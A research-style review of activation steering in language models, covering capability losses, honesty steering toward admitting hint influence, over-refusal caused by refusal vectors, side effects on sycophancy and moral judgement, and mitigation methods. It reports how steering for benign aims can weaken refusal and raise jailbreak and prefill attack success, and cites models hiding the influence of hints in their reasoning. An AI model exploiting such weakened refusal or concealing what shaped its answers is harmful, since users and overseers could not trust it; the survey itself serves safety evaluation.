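| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.2 | 75.0 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 81.1 | 81.4 |

Llama lost accuracy in all six steered conditions, by an average of six points. Its largest loss, 8.5 points, is about a quarter of its margin above guessing. Adding a vector and subtracting it both lowered accuracy, so the losses probably came from disturbing the activations rather than from the traits themselves.

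The largest change, 12.3 points, is a gain in Qwen 7B. Steering a model toward short-sightedness or self-awareness is unlikely to teach it academic subjects. Without steering, Qwen 7B scored 20 points below the 3B model from the same family, which suggests that the test failed to register many of its answers. Steering may have raised the score by changing how the model formatted its answers.

Scores did not change at all in five of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and these results may not measure the effect of steering. Gemma scored exactly 22.0% in all seven conditions, below the 25% expected from guessing. All four Qwen models kept exactly the same TriviaQA score throughout, although changing the activations should flip at least a few answers. In two of the other seven combinations, the largest change exceeded five points. The statement that changes are typically below 5% still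 holds for the remaining results, but it rests on seven comparisons rather than 12.

### Admitting the influence of a hint

Nguyen and colleagues study a form of honesty that TruthfulQA does not cover. They give a model multiple-choice questions with an added hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. A model that follows the hint without mentioning it in its written reasoning leaves out part of the basis for its answer. The researchers apply steering at every generated token to move the model toward mentioning the hint, and a judge model checks whether the reasoning does so.

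Steering worked best in Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, where the share of replies that mentioned the hint rose from 62% to 89%. Among replies that chose the hinted answer, the share that never mentioned the hint fell from 31% to 5%. This second measurement matters more because a model can mention a hint that did not influence it.

Accuracy fell by seven points, or about 11 of the 160 questions. The model also chose the hinted wrong answer in 35% of cases, up from 32%, which could account for almost half of the loss. Accuracy hardly changed on GPQA or on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the gains there were also smaller, at six and ten points.

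Steering also increased the number of replies that looped or lost coherence, by an average of two to three points across the models. Part of this increase comes from the experimental design. The researchers kept only questions that the unsteered model had answered without breaking down, so almost any disturbance would raise the count. The experiments had no control with random vectors to account for the rest.

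That control would also help explain the gain. The gain barely changed when the strength tripled from 2.5 to 7.5, and nearly perpendicular vectors had similar effects. Both results would fit an effect that depends little on the vector's direction. But 29% of the MMLU replies began to mention the hint and only 3% stopped, and random disturbance seems unlikely to produce such a one-sided change.

With steering, 22% of Gemma-3 12B's replies on GPQA began to mention the professor's hint and 16% stopped, a net gain of six points. Counting only the replies that improved would make the vector look almost four times as effective. Occhipinti and colleagues reported recovering up to 46% of hidden influences with side effects below 5%, but that recovery rate counts only replies that were unfaithful before steering. Nguyen and colleagues give this as a reason why the two sets of results are not comparable.

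Steering did not help the smallest model, Gemma-3 4B. Pooled over four kinds of hint on GPQA, admissions went from 52% to 51%, and broken replies increased by two to seven percentage points, depending on the hint.

### Over-refusal as a cost of harmlessness

*PatchBench* (2026) tested a vector that steers a model toward refusal on every prompt, harmful or not. The researchers built the vector from harmless requests paired with either a refusal or a compliant reply. They added it across the middle half of the layers, at a strength chosen to increase refusals of harmful requests while limiting the loss of response quality. The model refused most harmful requests, but its performance on harmless ones still fell noticeably.

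The way they built the vector makes this outcome likely. Both sides of the contrast start from the same harmless requests, so their difference captures what separates a refusal from a compliant reply, but not what makes a request harmful.

Over-refusal also depends on the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) added refusal directions while models answered prompts they normally accept. One direction came from safety refusals and another from refusals for lack of knowledge. Refusals rose most in a Llama model, moderately in a Qwen model and least in a Gemma model. In Llama, each direction increased refusals on both safety and knowledge prompts, so steering for safety could also make a model decline ordinary factual questions.

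The text of the refusals also needs checking. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes steering with a direction taken from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Steering GPT-OSS at a strength of 400 made it refuse 53% of jailbreaks, but its output on harmless prompts failed the researchers' inspection. The researchers identified refusals only by their opening words.

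A low attack success rate is therefore incomplete evidence. Cao and colleagues (2024) reduced the success rate of one attack on Llama 2 from 16% to 0% by subtracting their vector. The attack appends a string of characters that an algorithm has optimised against the unsteered model, so changing the model's activations might stop the string from working even if the model is no better at recognising harm. A difference-of-means vector left the success rate at 16%, so not every change to the activations stops the attack, but the experiment needed a matching set of harmless requests.

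Vectors that aren't meant to change refusal can also cause over-refusal. In Qwen models, Li and colleagues found that steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while steering toward self-awareness reduced them. The first vector points partly along the model's refusal direction, and the second partly against it. An honesty vector could overlap with refusal in the same way, so it also needs to be tested for over-refusal.

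When harmful requests are rare, a small increase in over-refusal can affect many more people than the added safety does. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 requests are harmful. Steering that raises the refusal rate for harmful requests from 60% to 95% stops three or four more of them. It may also make the model refuse an extra 2% of harmless requests, or about 200. Steering can still be worthwhile, because one harmful reply may do far more damage than one unnecessary refusal. The refusal rate for harmless requests should be measured on ordinary traffic as well as on prompts designed to look dangerous, because those prompts overstate how often typical users would be refused.

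*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measures attack success on 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts, over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and accuracy on 200 MMLU questions. The MMLU test is the weak part of this design because, with 200 questions, its margin of error is six or seven points, which is larger than most of the losses in the other studies.

### Moral judgement

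Sauter and Schirmer give the most detailed curve of exam accuracy against steering strength. They present a model with dilemmas in which it can keep or break a moral rule, then add a detail that might change its choice. The detail can be a benefit of breaking the rule, a vivid description of suffering, or a close relationship. For example, a model might refuse to smuggle medicine for a stranger but agree to do it for its user's child. They measure how much the detail raises the probability that the model breaks the rule.

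The steering vector is the average difference in activations between dilemmas with and without the detail, with more weight on dilemmas where the detail changed the model's choice most. The researchers add the vector at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then rescale each activation to its original length. On 32 new dilemmas, each unit of steering strength changed the effect of the detail by 2.2 points for benefits, 2.6 for suffering and 1.7 for relationships.

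They measured MMLU at 11 strengths from −5 to 5. The unsteered score was 68.8%, and the lowest scores for the three vectors were 67.7%, 65.8% and 65.7%, all at −5. For the vector based on suffering, the losses in points were:

| Size of the strength | Loss when subtracting the vector | Loss when adding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

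When the researchers add the vector, the loss is close to quadratic, as Wolf and colleagues' theory predicts for random disturbances. When they subtract it, the loss starts immediately and then accelerates, which suggests a systematic effect on top of the random one.

Few uses would need a strength of −5. According to the researchers' straight-line fits, cancelling the average effect of a detail takes a strength of about −4 for benefits, −1 for suffering and between −3 and −4 for relationships. At those strengths, the MMLU score falls by about 0.7 points for benefits, 0.5 points for suffering and between 1.5 and 2.2 points for relationships. The effects are averages over a small set of dilemmas, so the same strength will overcorrect some and undercorrect others.

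The losses were larger on ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement. Subtracting the vector for benefits lowered the average score by four points, more than the one to three points that Sauter and Schirmer describe as the loss across their benchmarks. Accuracy on two of the five parts, duties and justice, stayed at about 50% at every steering strength, as if the model were guessing between two answers. The average loss on the other three parts was 6.6 points. In the part on everyday morality, subtracting the vector for suffering lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 58.6%.

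This pattern is consistent with a moral vector interfering most with questions related to morality. But adding the same vector slightly raised the score on everyday morality, while it lowered the score on virtues from 86.8% to 78.3%. An average over many subjects can hide such changes, so studies of moral steering should report results on related subjects separately.

### Which comparisons isolate a cause

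Steering strength is the best-supported explanation for the size of a loss. Sauter and Schirmer vary the strength while keeping the model, vector, layer and questions fixed, so their curve shows its effect directly. Strengths are harder to compare between studies because their coefficients are in different units, so a small loss may only mean that the steering was weak.

The kind of vector could also matter. Li and colleagues take their vectors from the letter at the end of a multiple-choice answer, while Cao and colleagues (2024) train theirs on written responses. Both steered Llama 2 7B Chat at almost the same layer, but Li and colleagues found MMLU losses of up to 8.5 points and Cao and colleagues found a loss of 0.5. A vector taken at an answer letter might interfere with choosing a letter, which is the step MMLU tests. But the two groups also used different traits and strengths, and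 they must have run MMLU differently, because their scores for the unsteered model were 59.6% and 45.9%. The comparison therefore doesn't show what caused the difference in losses.

Sauter and Schirmer tested question formats directly and found that vectors from questions with answers labelled A and B controlled the model's choices better than vectors from other formats. This isolates the effect of format on the steering gain, but they did not compare how much the formats damaged capability or coherence.

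Evidence about model size is weaker. The worst MMLU losses for the four Qwen2.5 models, from smallest to largest, were 0.1, 3.2, 3.2 and 1.6 points, with no clear trend. The steered layer also varied, from 63% to 75% of the way through the model, and the 7B model's scores are doubtful. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, only the largest model responded reliably to steering, but it came from a different family than one of the two smaller models, and each model had its own steering layers.

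None of these studies isolates how the choice of layer affects the damage from steering. Nguyen and colleagues steered Gemma-3 12B at layer 3 for BBH, layer 10 for MMLU and layer 15 for GPQA, so, as they acknowledge, the seven-point loss on MMLU could come from the layer, the questions or both. Cao and colleagues (2024) compared layers with everything else fixed, but measured only how well the vector steered.

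The choice of test matters, since *Inference-Time Intervention* raised MMLU scores but made the model worse at predicting web text. The newer studies could also miss some costs, because Sauter and Schirmer's capability tests are all multiple-choice, and the judges in the other two 2026 studies looked only for incomprehensible or broken replies, not for irrelevant ones.

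## Unwanted changes in other safety behaviour

A steered model can keep its exam scores and fluency and still become more sycophantic, make worse moral judgements or comply more readily with harmful requests. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered three models to make fewer false or unsupported statements (hallucinations). Scores typically changed by about one percentage point on two reasoning exams, but by about seven on a test of everyday moral judgement, mostly for the worse. *SteeringSafety* calls such side effects entanglement.

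### Overlapping directions

If the directions for two behaviours were perpendicular, a push along one would not move the activation along the other. In practice, directions often overlap. Suppose a is a model's honesty direction and b its refusal direction, both of length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.3. A push of length 10 along a then also moves the activation along b:

movement along b = 10 × (a · b) = 10 × 0.3 = 3

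The effect of a movement of 3 depends on how far apart answered and refused requests lie along b. If their averages are 30 apart, the movement covers a tenth of the distance and changes only borderline requests into refusals. If they are 6 apart, it moves a typical answered request halfway to the refused average. With a cosine of −0.3, the honesty vector would instead move every activation 3 units away from refusal, making the model easier to misuse.

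Some of the overlap may come from the contrasting examples, for instance if refusals are more common among the honest answers than among the dishonest ones.

An operator can remove the overlap with b by steering with a − 0.3b, which keeps 95% of a's length and so should still steer toward honesty. Li and colleagues tested this kind of subtraction on vectors that had changed how often jailbreaks succeeded. Removing the refusal component undid some of the change but did not fully restore the model's original safety, so overlap with that one direction did not fully explain the side effects. The vectors' effect on jailbreak success also grew with model size, so larger models may not be safer to steer in this respect.

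The rest of the change must have another source. Refusal may depend on several directions instead of one, as some work that Siu and colleagues cite suggests. Later layers could also turn a push with no refusal component into one that has it.

### Side effects across 18 datasets

Siu and colleagues compared five steering methods on 18 datasets, using instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Contrastive Activation Addition and two methods based on principal components add a vector to the activations. The other two methods use the difference of means. One deletes the activation's component along that direction, and the other resets the component to a typical value.

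The researchers steered models toward less hallucination and less social bias. They also suppressed refusal, to learn how other behaviours depend on it. They did not steer toward more refusal, because earlier studies had found that this makes models refuse everything, and because the unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests. The benchmark therefore gives only indirect evidence about harmlessness steering.

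With each score y between 0 and 1, the two main measures are:

effectiveness = average of (steered y − unsteered y) / (1 − unsteered y), over the target's datasets

entanglement = √(average of (steered y − unsteered y)²), over all other datasets

Suppose steering raises the target score from 0.60 to 0.70. Effectiveness is 0.25, because the gain is a quarter of the distance to a perfect score. If the scores on four other datasets change by −12, +2, 0 and −4 points, entanglement is √((144 + 4 + 0 + 16)/4), or 6.4 points. Squaring gives the 12-point loss most of the weight. It also removes the signs, so improvements of the same sizes would give the same result.

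Squaring the changes removes their signs, so the researchers separated harmful changes from beneficial ones. Of 990 changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes made up 84% of the squared total, so they were larger as well as more common.

Here is the entanglement for each kind of steering, in percentage points, averaged over methods and models:

| Steering toward | Reasoning | Social behaviour | Moral judgement | Epistemic integrity |
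|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less hallucination | 1.1 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| Less bias | 0.8 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Less refusal | 0.9 | 12.9 | 9.7 | 6.6 |

Social behaviour covers sycophancy, favouring the developer's own products, posing as a person and prolonging conversations. Epistemic integrity combines TruthfulQA with a test for "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a user's opinion while rewording it.

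Some individual results were far worse than these averages. The largest loss in social behaviour was 76%, and suppressing refusal lowered moral judgement by up to 26%.

The direction of a side effect is also hard to predict. Steering against hallucination moved political views by up to 25% to the right in one model and up to 28% to the left in another. In Llama, steering against unsupported claims also affected a closely related fault, contradicting text the user supplies. The principal-component method reduced such contradictions, and Contrastive Activation Addition increased them. Steering Llama toward better moral judgement raised its scores by up to 21%, but two of the most effective methods also increased social bias and unsupported claims.

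Suppressing refusal mostly improved epistemic integrity. In Llama and Qwen, one method also reduced sneaking, which is when a model rewords a user's views unfaithfully. Steering toward harmlessness might therefore increase sneaking, although the benchmark did not test this.

These side effects occurred even though the researchers screened for damage. By default, they discard any setting that changes the probabilities of the first token in replies to ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled.

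Dividing effectiveness by entanglement gives a ratio for comparing methods, but the ratio can be high for a vector that does very little. For example, a vector that closes 4% of the distance to a perfect score with side effects of half a point has a ratio of 8. One of the principal-component methods got ratios above 7 for bias in Gemma and Qwen despite low effectiveness.

Siu and colleagues limit replies to 64 tokens and report no coherence score. Herbster and colleagues criticise steering evaluations in general for omitting such a score. A confused reply is unlikely to flatter the user, so a model that steering has made less coherent could be scored as less sycophantic. On the political test, steered versions of Llama gave no valid answer to two thirds of the questions, so Siu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two options instead. The reported political shifts therefore measure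 changes in these probabilities and may not match what a user would read.

The benchmark could also understate side effects. The additive methods used vectors of length 1 at strengths of up to 3, and the search often selected that maximum. Stronger steering might have caused larger changes in both the target behaviour and other behaviours. The results for social behaviour are the least precise, because those tests have about 110 prompts each and depend on a judge model. Siu and colleagues advise reading them as trends.

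### Three kinds of specificity

Steering is specific if it changes only what the operator meant to change. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity into three kinds:

- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated skills survive. They measure it with perplexity, MMLU and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays as it was. When an operator reduces over-refusal, for example, the model should still refuse harmful requests.
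- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also holds up in unfamiliar conditions, such as when a user adds a jailbreak to the request.

In a review of 12 earlier methods and benchmarks, eight had measured general specificity, two control specificity and none robust specificity.

Goyal and Daumé steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They compared five methods and designed each one to preserve refusals of harmful requests. These are the results for difference of means, before and after steering. The safety scores come from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, and higher scores mean safer responses.

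| Model | Harmless requests answered (%) | MMLU (%) | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety with a jailbreak added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 92 | 55 → 48 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84 → 94 | 62 → 59 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 100 | 49 → 50 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 → 81 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Three of the four models kept nearly all of their MMLU score. The seven-point fall in Llama-3.1-8B was not statistically significant, but 500 questions are too few to rule out a real loss. Safety fell by at most eight points on plain harmful requests, but by 15 to 28 points when a jailbreak was added. The other methods had the same weakness. Robustness fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of method and model.

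The choice of steering strength may have contributed to the decline. The researchers chose the strength that gave the largest gap between the shares of harmless and plain harmful requests answered, without considering jailbreaks. In a plot of Qwen's activations, harmful requests with a jailbreak also lay close to harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model answer harmless requests may affect both. The plot shows only two dimensions and does not prove that this caused the decline. Tuning on known jailbreaks might help, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the protection may not extend to new ones.

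The same framework can apply to honesty, but the operator must first decide which related behaviours should stay fixed. Reasonable choices include refusing harmful requests, keeping confidential information private and not confessing to mistakes the model did not make. A robustness test would check these behaviours again when a user applies pressure, for example by insisting that an honest assistant must reveal everything it knows.

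### Bias steering after fine-tuning

A steering vector can also improve a score without having its intended effect. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025) steered pretrained and fine-tuned models away from social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, but in the fine-tuned ones it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs.

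A made-up example shows how a single score could hide this:

| | Stereotyped | Counter-stereotyped | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| With steering | 38% | 47% | 15% |

If the bias score counts stereotyped outputs as a share of the first two columns, it falls from 57% to 45%. This drop overstates the improvement, because the model produces almost as many stereotyped outputs as before. Most of the change comes from a decrease in unrelated outputs.

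Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, which brings unrelated behaviours closer together and makes steering less precise. This explanation is a hypothesis, and their result concerns bias, not honesty. The possibility still matters to most operators because the models people use are nearly always fine-tuned. A vector that works without side effects in a base model needs retesting in the version people will use.

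### Weaker refusal after steering for benign aims

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) found that steering a model toward truthfulness can weaken its refusal of harmful requests, even when the developer builds the vector entirely from harmless data. Steering for better reasoning or fewer unnecessary refusals can have the same effect. The effect was larger when attackers used jailbreaks, with success rates above 80% on standard benchmarks. The attackers did not need access to the steering itself.

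*The Rogue Scalpel* found that steering with random vectors can weaken refusal. Overlap with a single refusal direction is unlikely to explain this, because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. Refusal seems to be sensitive to disturbance in general, so low cosine similarity with the refusal direction does not show that a vector is safe.

### Checks to run beside the capability tests

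An operator should run these checks with and without steering, at the exact strength planned for use:

- Test harmful requests both as plain questions and with a varied set of known jailbreaks. In Goyal and Daumé's experiments, the plain questions missed most of the damage. This applies to honesty vectors too, because steering for truthfulness has weakened refusal.
- Test ordinary harmless requests for over-refusal. Li and colleagues found more false refusals even with vectors that had nothing to do with safety.
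- Measure sycophancy and moral judgement. In *SteeringSafety*, these changed several times as much as reasoning did. Political views need a test as well, because they shifted in opposite directions in different models.
- Score close relatives of the target separately. A vector against unsupported claims can make a model contradict supplied text more often, and one combined hallucination score could hide this.
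- Report every change with its sign, and count all types of output. Entanglement scores hide whether a change was harmful, and a bias score can improve because unrelated outputs have disappeared.
- Run the safety tests with random vectors of the same length. If they weaken refusal as much as the honesty vector does, a cleaner honesty vector won't solve the problem, and the operator should try a lower strength or another layer.
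- Rate the coherence and relevance of the same replies that the safety tests score, so that broken text doesn't pass for safe behaviour. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) provides a suite that measures language quality, general capability, jailbreak resistance, social bias and truthfulness over a range of strengths.
- Repeat the checks after any further fine-tuning, since Raedler and colleagues found that steering affected different outputs in fine-tuned models.

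## Ways to lower the cost

The simplest way to reduce the damage from steering is to steer less, but that also reduces the gain. If the gain is linear in strength and the loss is quadratic, halving the strength halves the gain and removes three quarters of the loss, so a method that only weakens the vector can look impressive. A fair test compares methods at settings where they change the behaviour by the same amount, but many studies do not do this. Many also test only refusal or toxicity, so it is unclear how well their methods would work for honesty.

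### Steering only when it is needed

Conditional steering adds the vector only when the model's activations pass a test. Conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues published in 2025, steers only when the activations have a high enough cosine similarity to a direction taken from contrasting examples.

The cost then depends on the detector's errors:

average loss on harmless requests = false-alarm rate × loss when steered

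average gain on harmful requests = detection rate × gain when steered

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, and that the detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not steered | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

About 85% of the steered requests are harmless, but conditional steering still does far less damage than uniform steering. If steering spoils one harmless reply in ten, uniform steering would spoil 990 replies and conditional steering about 50. In exchange, the operator loses a tenth of the gain from steering. The remaining damage is unlikely to be spread evenly across users. A nurse who often asks about overdoses could trigger the detector most of the time and get worse replies than everyone else.

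Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, tried two detectors with Llama 2 7B Chat. One was a logistic regression on the activations at layer 20, which wrongly flagged 20% of the questions in MT-Bench. The other was Llama Guard 2, which flagged none of them. On a benchmark of harmful requests and jailbreaks, they flagged 67% and 70% of prompts. The researchers then steered toward refusal at a strength of 0.5:

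| | Successful attacks | MT-Bench (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20.3% | 6.53 |
| Steering every prompt | 19.3% | 6.05 |
| Steering prompts flagged by the regression | 19.6% | 6.43 |
| Steering prompts flagged by Llama Guard 2 | 20.0% | 6.53 |

Using Llama Guard 2 as the detector eliminated the loss on MT-Bench, but also most of the gain. That gain was only one point, measured on a benchmark of between 900 and 1,800 prompts, so differences this small could be due to chance. If they are real, the detector mostly missed the attacks that steering would have stopped. That is plausible, because a jailbreak that disguises a request from the model may also disguise it from the detector.

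Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the yes-or-no decision with a gate g between 0 and 1, which they compute separately for every token at every steered layer. For an added vector, the method amounts to:

g = S(θ·h + b)

h' = h + g·αv

S is an S-shaped function with values from 0 to 1, and θ and b come from a logistic regression. A token with a gate of 0.9 gets 90% of the steering, and one with a gate of 0.02 gets 2%.

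To train the gate, the researchers contrast texts that show the unwanted behaviour with a control set of neutral texts that steering should leave unchanged. They average the activations over each text because nobody has labelled which tokens make a text toxic. Before training, they also reduce the activations to a few principal components, because with thousands of dimensions and few examples, a classifier could separate the two groups by chance.

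A gate doesn't work at a layer whose activations do not distinguish the two groups. The regression gives every token a value near 0.5, so the gate steers them all at about half strength. The researchers suggest skipping layers where the classifier's accuracy is low.

Their gate improved the trade-off between toxicity and general performance for several steering methods, and it outperformed CAST. They compared whole trade-off curves, which is a good way to judge methods at equal effect. But the text experiments concern toxicity, which is often visible in individual words. Dishonesty would be harder for a gate to detect, because a lie can consist entirely of ordinary words and an omission has no token to flag.

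### Choosing a push that spares ordinary inputs

AlphaSteer, which Sheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds the condition into the push itself. Instead of adding a fixed vector, it multiplies the activation by a matrix M and adds the result:

h' = h + αMh

Training chooses M so that Mh points toward refusal when the request is harmful, under the constraint that Mh is zero when the request is benign. This constraint places benign activations in the null space of M, the set of vectors that M maps to zero.

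Suppose that each activation has three numbers and that the first two are always equal for benign requests, as in (3, 3, 5) or (1, 1, 2). Let the rows of M be (2, −2, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Each number in Mh is one row multiplied by h:

| Request | h | Mh |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | (3, 3, 5) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Slightly unusual | (4, 3, 4) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Harmful | (5, 3, 4) | (4, 2, 0) |

The push always points along (2, 1, 0), and its size depends on how much the first two numbers differ. Benign requests get no push at any strength α.

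Real benign activations don't follow such an exact rule. They vary a lot in some directions and a little in nearly all the others, so the method has to treat directions with very little variation as empty, and the activations of benign requests still shift slightly. The method will also barely steer a jailbreak whose activations look benign. For activations of 4,096 numbers, a full matrix M has about 17 million entries. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues add that M is large enough to overfit when examples are scarce. They found that their gate reduced toxicity more than AlphaSteer did while preserving more of the model's performance.

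AlphaSteer is a method for steering refusal, and using it for honesty would require a different set of benign activations. The same question can get an honest or a dishonest reply, so the operator would have to collect activations from honest replies, not just from harmless prompts.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, found that a null-space constraint can also remove the benefit of steering. They studied query steering, which acts inside the attention heads. In each head, the current token has a query vector q, and every token it can attend to has a key vector k. The score q·k/√d, where d is the length of the list of numbers in q, determines how much attention the current token pays to the other one. Adding αr to the query changes the score of token j by:

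change in score = α(r·kⱼ)/√d

Attention depends only on the differences between tokens' scores, so raising every score by the same amount does not change it. Suppose a maths problem states a price, and the price has a score of 3 while ten filler words each have a score of 0. The price gets 67% of the attention. If steering lowers its score by 1 and raises the others by 1, its share falls to 21%. In one example, a model steered toward power-seeking claimed that a pizza's price was missing from a problem that stated it.

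On ordinary tasks with about 250 tokens of context, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. Luo and colleagues call these the focus tokens. Stronger steering moved more attention from the focus tokens to other tokens, which supports their diagnosis that rerouted attention causes much of the damage.

Their first remedy, following AlphaSteer, was to remove from r the main directions in which keys vary. This protected performance, but removing directions that accounted for only 20% of the variation eliminated most of the steering effect. Query steering works only by changing attention, so preventing all such changes also prevents steering.

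Their final method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), blocks only the harmful movement:

1. Run the unsteered model on ordinary tasks and record each head's focus tokens.
2. Subtract the keys of other tokens from the keys of focus tokens, and find the few directions that account for 90% of the squared size of these differences.
3. Remove those directions from r. If the only such direction were (1, 0), for example, r = (3, 4) would become (0, 4).
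4. Do this only in the 20% of heads where r would disturb the balance most, and use the original r in the others.

Steering can still move attention from one focus token to another. Here are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| | TruthfulQA | GSM8K (maths) | ARC (science) | HellaSwag (common sense) | IFBench (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 75.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 26.2 |
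| Query steering | 66.1 | 22.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 11.5 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 66.6 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 25.0 |
| CAST | 58.2 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 55.0 | 18.2 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 76.8 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.5 |

The TruthfulQA score combines truthfulness with informativeness. The other columns are averages over four steering targets, which are truthfulness, power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility.

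Query steering and SKOP can be compared fairly because they raised TruthfulQA scores by almost the same amount, and the target was truthfulness rather than refusal. Maths scores fell by 9 points with SKOP and 53 with query steering. This is good evidence for SKOP, but the 53-point drop is larger than ordinary steering would cause, because the researchers chose the strength that maximised each target behaviour without limiting the damage to capabilities. At the strength they chose, Contrastive Activation Addition scored at chance level on ARC, and an operator running a sensible search would have rejected that setting.

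The table can't be used to rank the other methods, because they changed the behaviour by different amounts. But it does show that CAST steered on many maths questions where it should not have. CAST lost 33 points on maths, whereas a perfect detector would have left the scores on all four capability tests unchanged, because their questions need no correction.

SKOP also helped with long documents. The researchers steered the model toward putting its replies in quotation marks while it looked up facts hidden in 16,000 tokens of text. Without steering, the model found 97.8% of the facts. With query steering, it found 72.6% and put 36.4% of its replies in quotation marks. With SKOP, it found 88.2% and put 71.6% of its replies in quotation marks.

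An operator can't simply apply SKOP to a vector in the residual stream. Such a vector changes queries, keys and the feed-forward network together, so removing one set of directions from it does not isolate the effect on attention.

### Training the vector for both goals

A difference of means takes no account of damage. SPLIT, the method that Xu and colleagues derive from their analysis of preference and utility, trains a vector to improve the first without sacrificing the second. With L₊ for the negative log-probability of the answer that shows the concept, and L₋ for that of the opposite answer, training minimises:

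λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ·max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

The first two terms reward the vector for keeping both answers likely, which protects utility. The last term penalises it until L₋ exceeds L₊ by the margin θ. The constants λ₊, λ₋ and γ weight the terms.

With θ = 3, the penalty disappears once the wanted answer is about 20 times as likely as the unwanted one. Widening the gap further does not by itself reduce the loss. Without the first two terms, the vector could reach the same margin by making both answers unlikely, as long as the unwanted one's probability fell more.

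The second term would be a poor fit for honesty steering because it rewards the vector for keeping a dishonest answer plausible. An operator could use a larger margin or a smaller λ₋, but would then have to check how much of the protection remained.

Xu and colleagues tested SPLIT on ten concepts from AxBench. A judge model rated how strongly each reply showed the concept, from 0 to 2, and a combined score also took fluency and instruction-following into account:

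| | Gemma-2-9B: concept | Gemma-2-9B: combined | Qwen-2.5-7B: concept | Qwen-2.5-7B: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.16 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| RePS, an earlier training method | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.74 | 1.64 |
| SPLIT | 1.85 | 1.65 | 1.81 | 1.65 |

Training the vector made a large difference, but RePS already achieved most of that improvement. In Qwen, SPLIT raised the combined score by only 0.01. Its concept scores are also higher, so its advantage does not come from weaker steering, but the comparison does not hold the steering effect equal. The other tests covered psychopathy and power-seeking. Xu and colleagues did not test honesty or refusal, and they acknowledge that safety-critical content remains largely unexplored.

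### Training the model to tolerate steering

Stickland and colleagues change the model instead of the steering vector. Before this change, steering Llama 2 7B Chat toward refusal at a strength of 0.75 lowered its MT-Bench score from 6.53 to 4.67. They estimate that losing one point on MT-Bench is roughly like halving the computing power used to train a model.

Their method, KL-then-steer, prepares the model in advance:

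1. Choose a concept such as crime and build a steering vector by contrasting sentences about it with sentences about something harmless, such as tennis.
2. Add the vector at a random strength, positive or negative, while the model processes ordinary requests.
3. Adjust the weights so that the steered model's next-token probabilities move closer to those of the original, unsteered model. The training measure is KL divergence.
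4. Repeat with new vectors, but leave about one batch in eight unsteered so that the model also keeps working normally without a vector.

Afterwards, the operator steers the trained model as usual. Training took about 12 hours on one GPU and used 200,000 ordinary requests.

Steering still worked on jailbreaks after this training, even though the training could have taught the model to ignore steering altogether. Stickland and colleagues attribute this result to the training data, which contained only ordinary questions. They also tested prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer and the model continues it.

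| Model | Strength | Jailbreak benchmark: successful attacks | Successful prefill attacks | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| After KL-then-steer | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| After KL-then-steer | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

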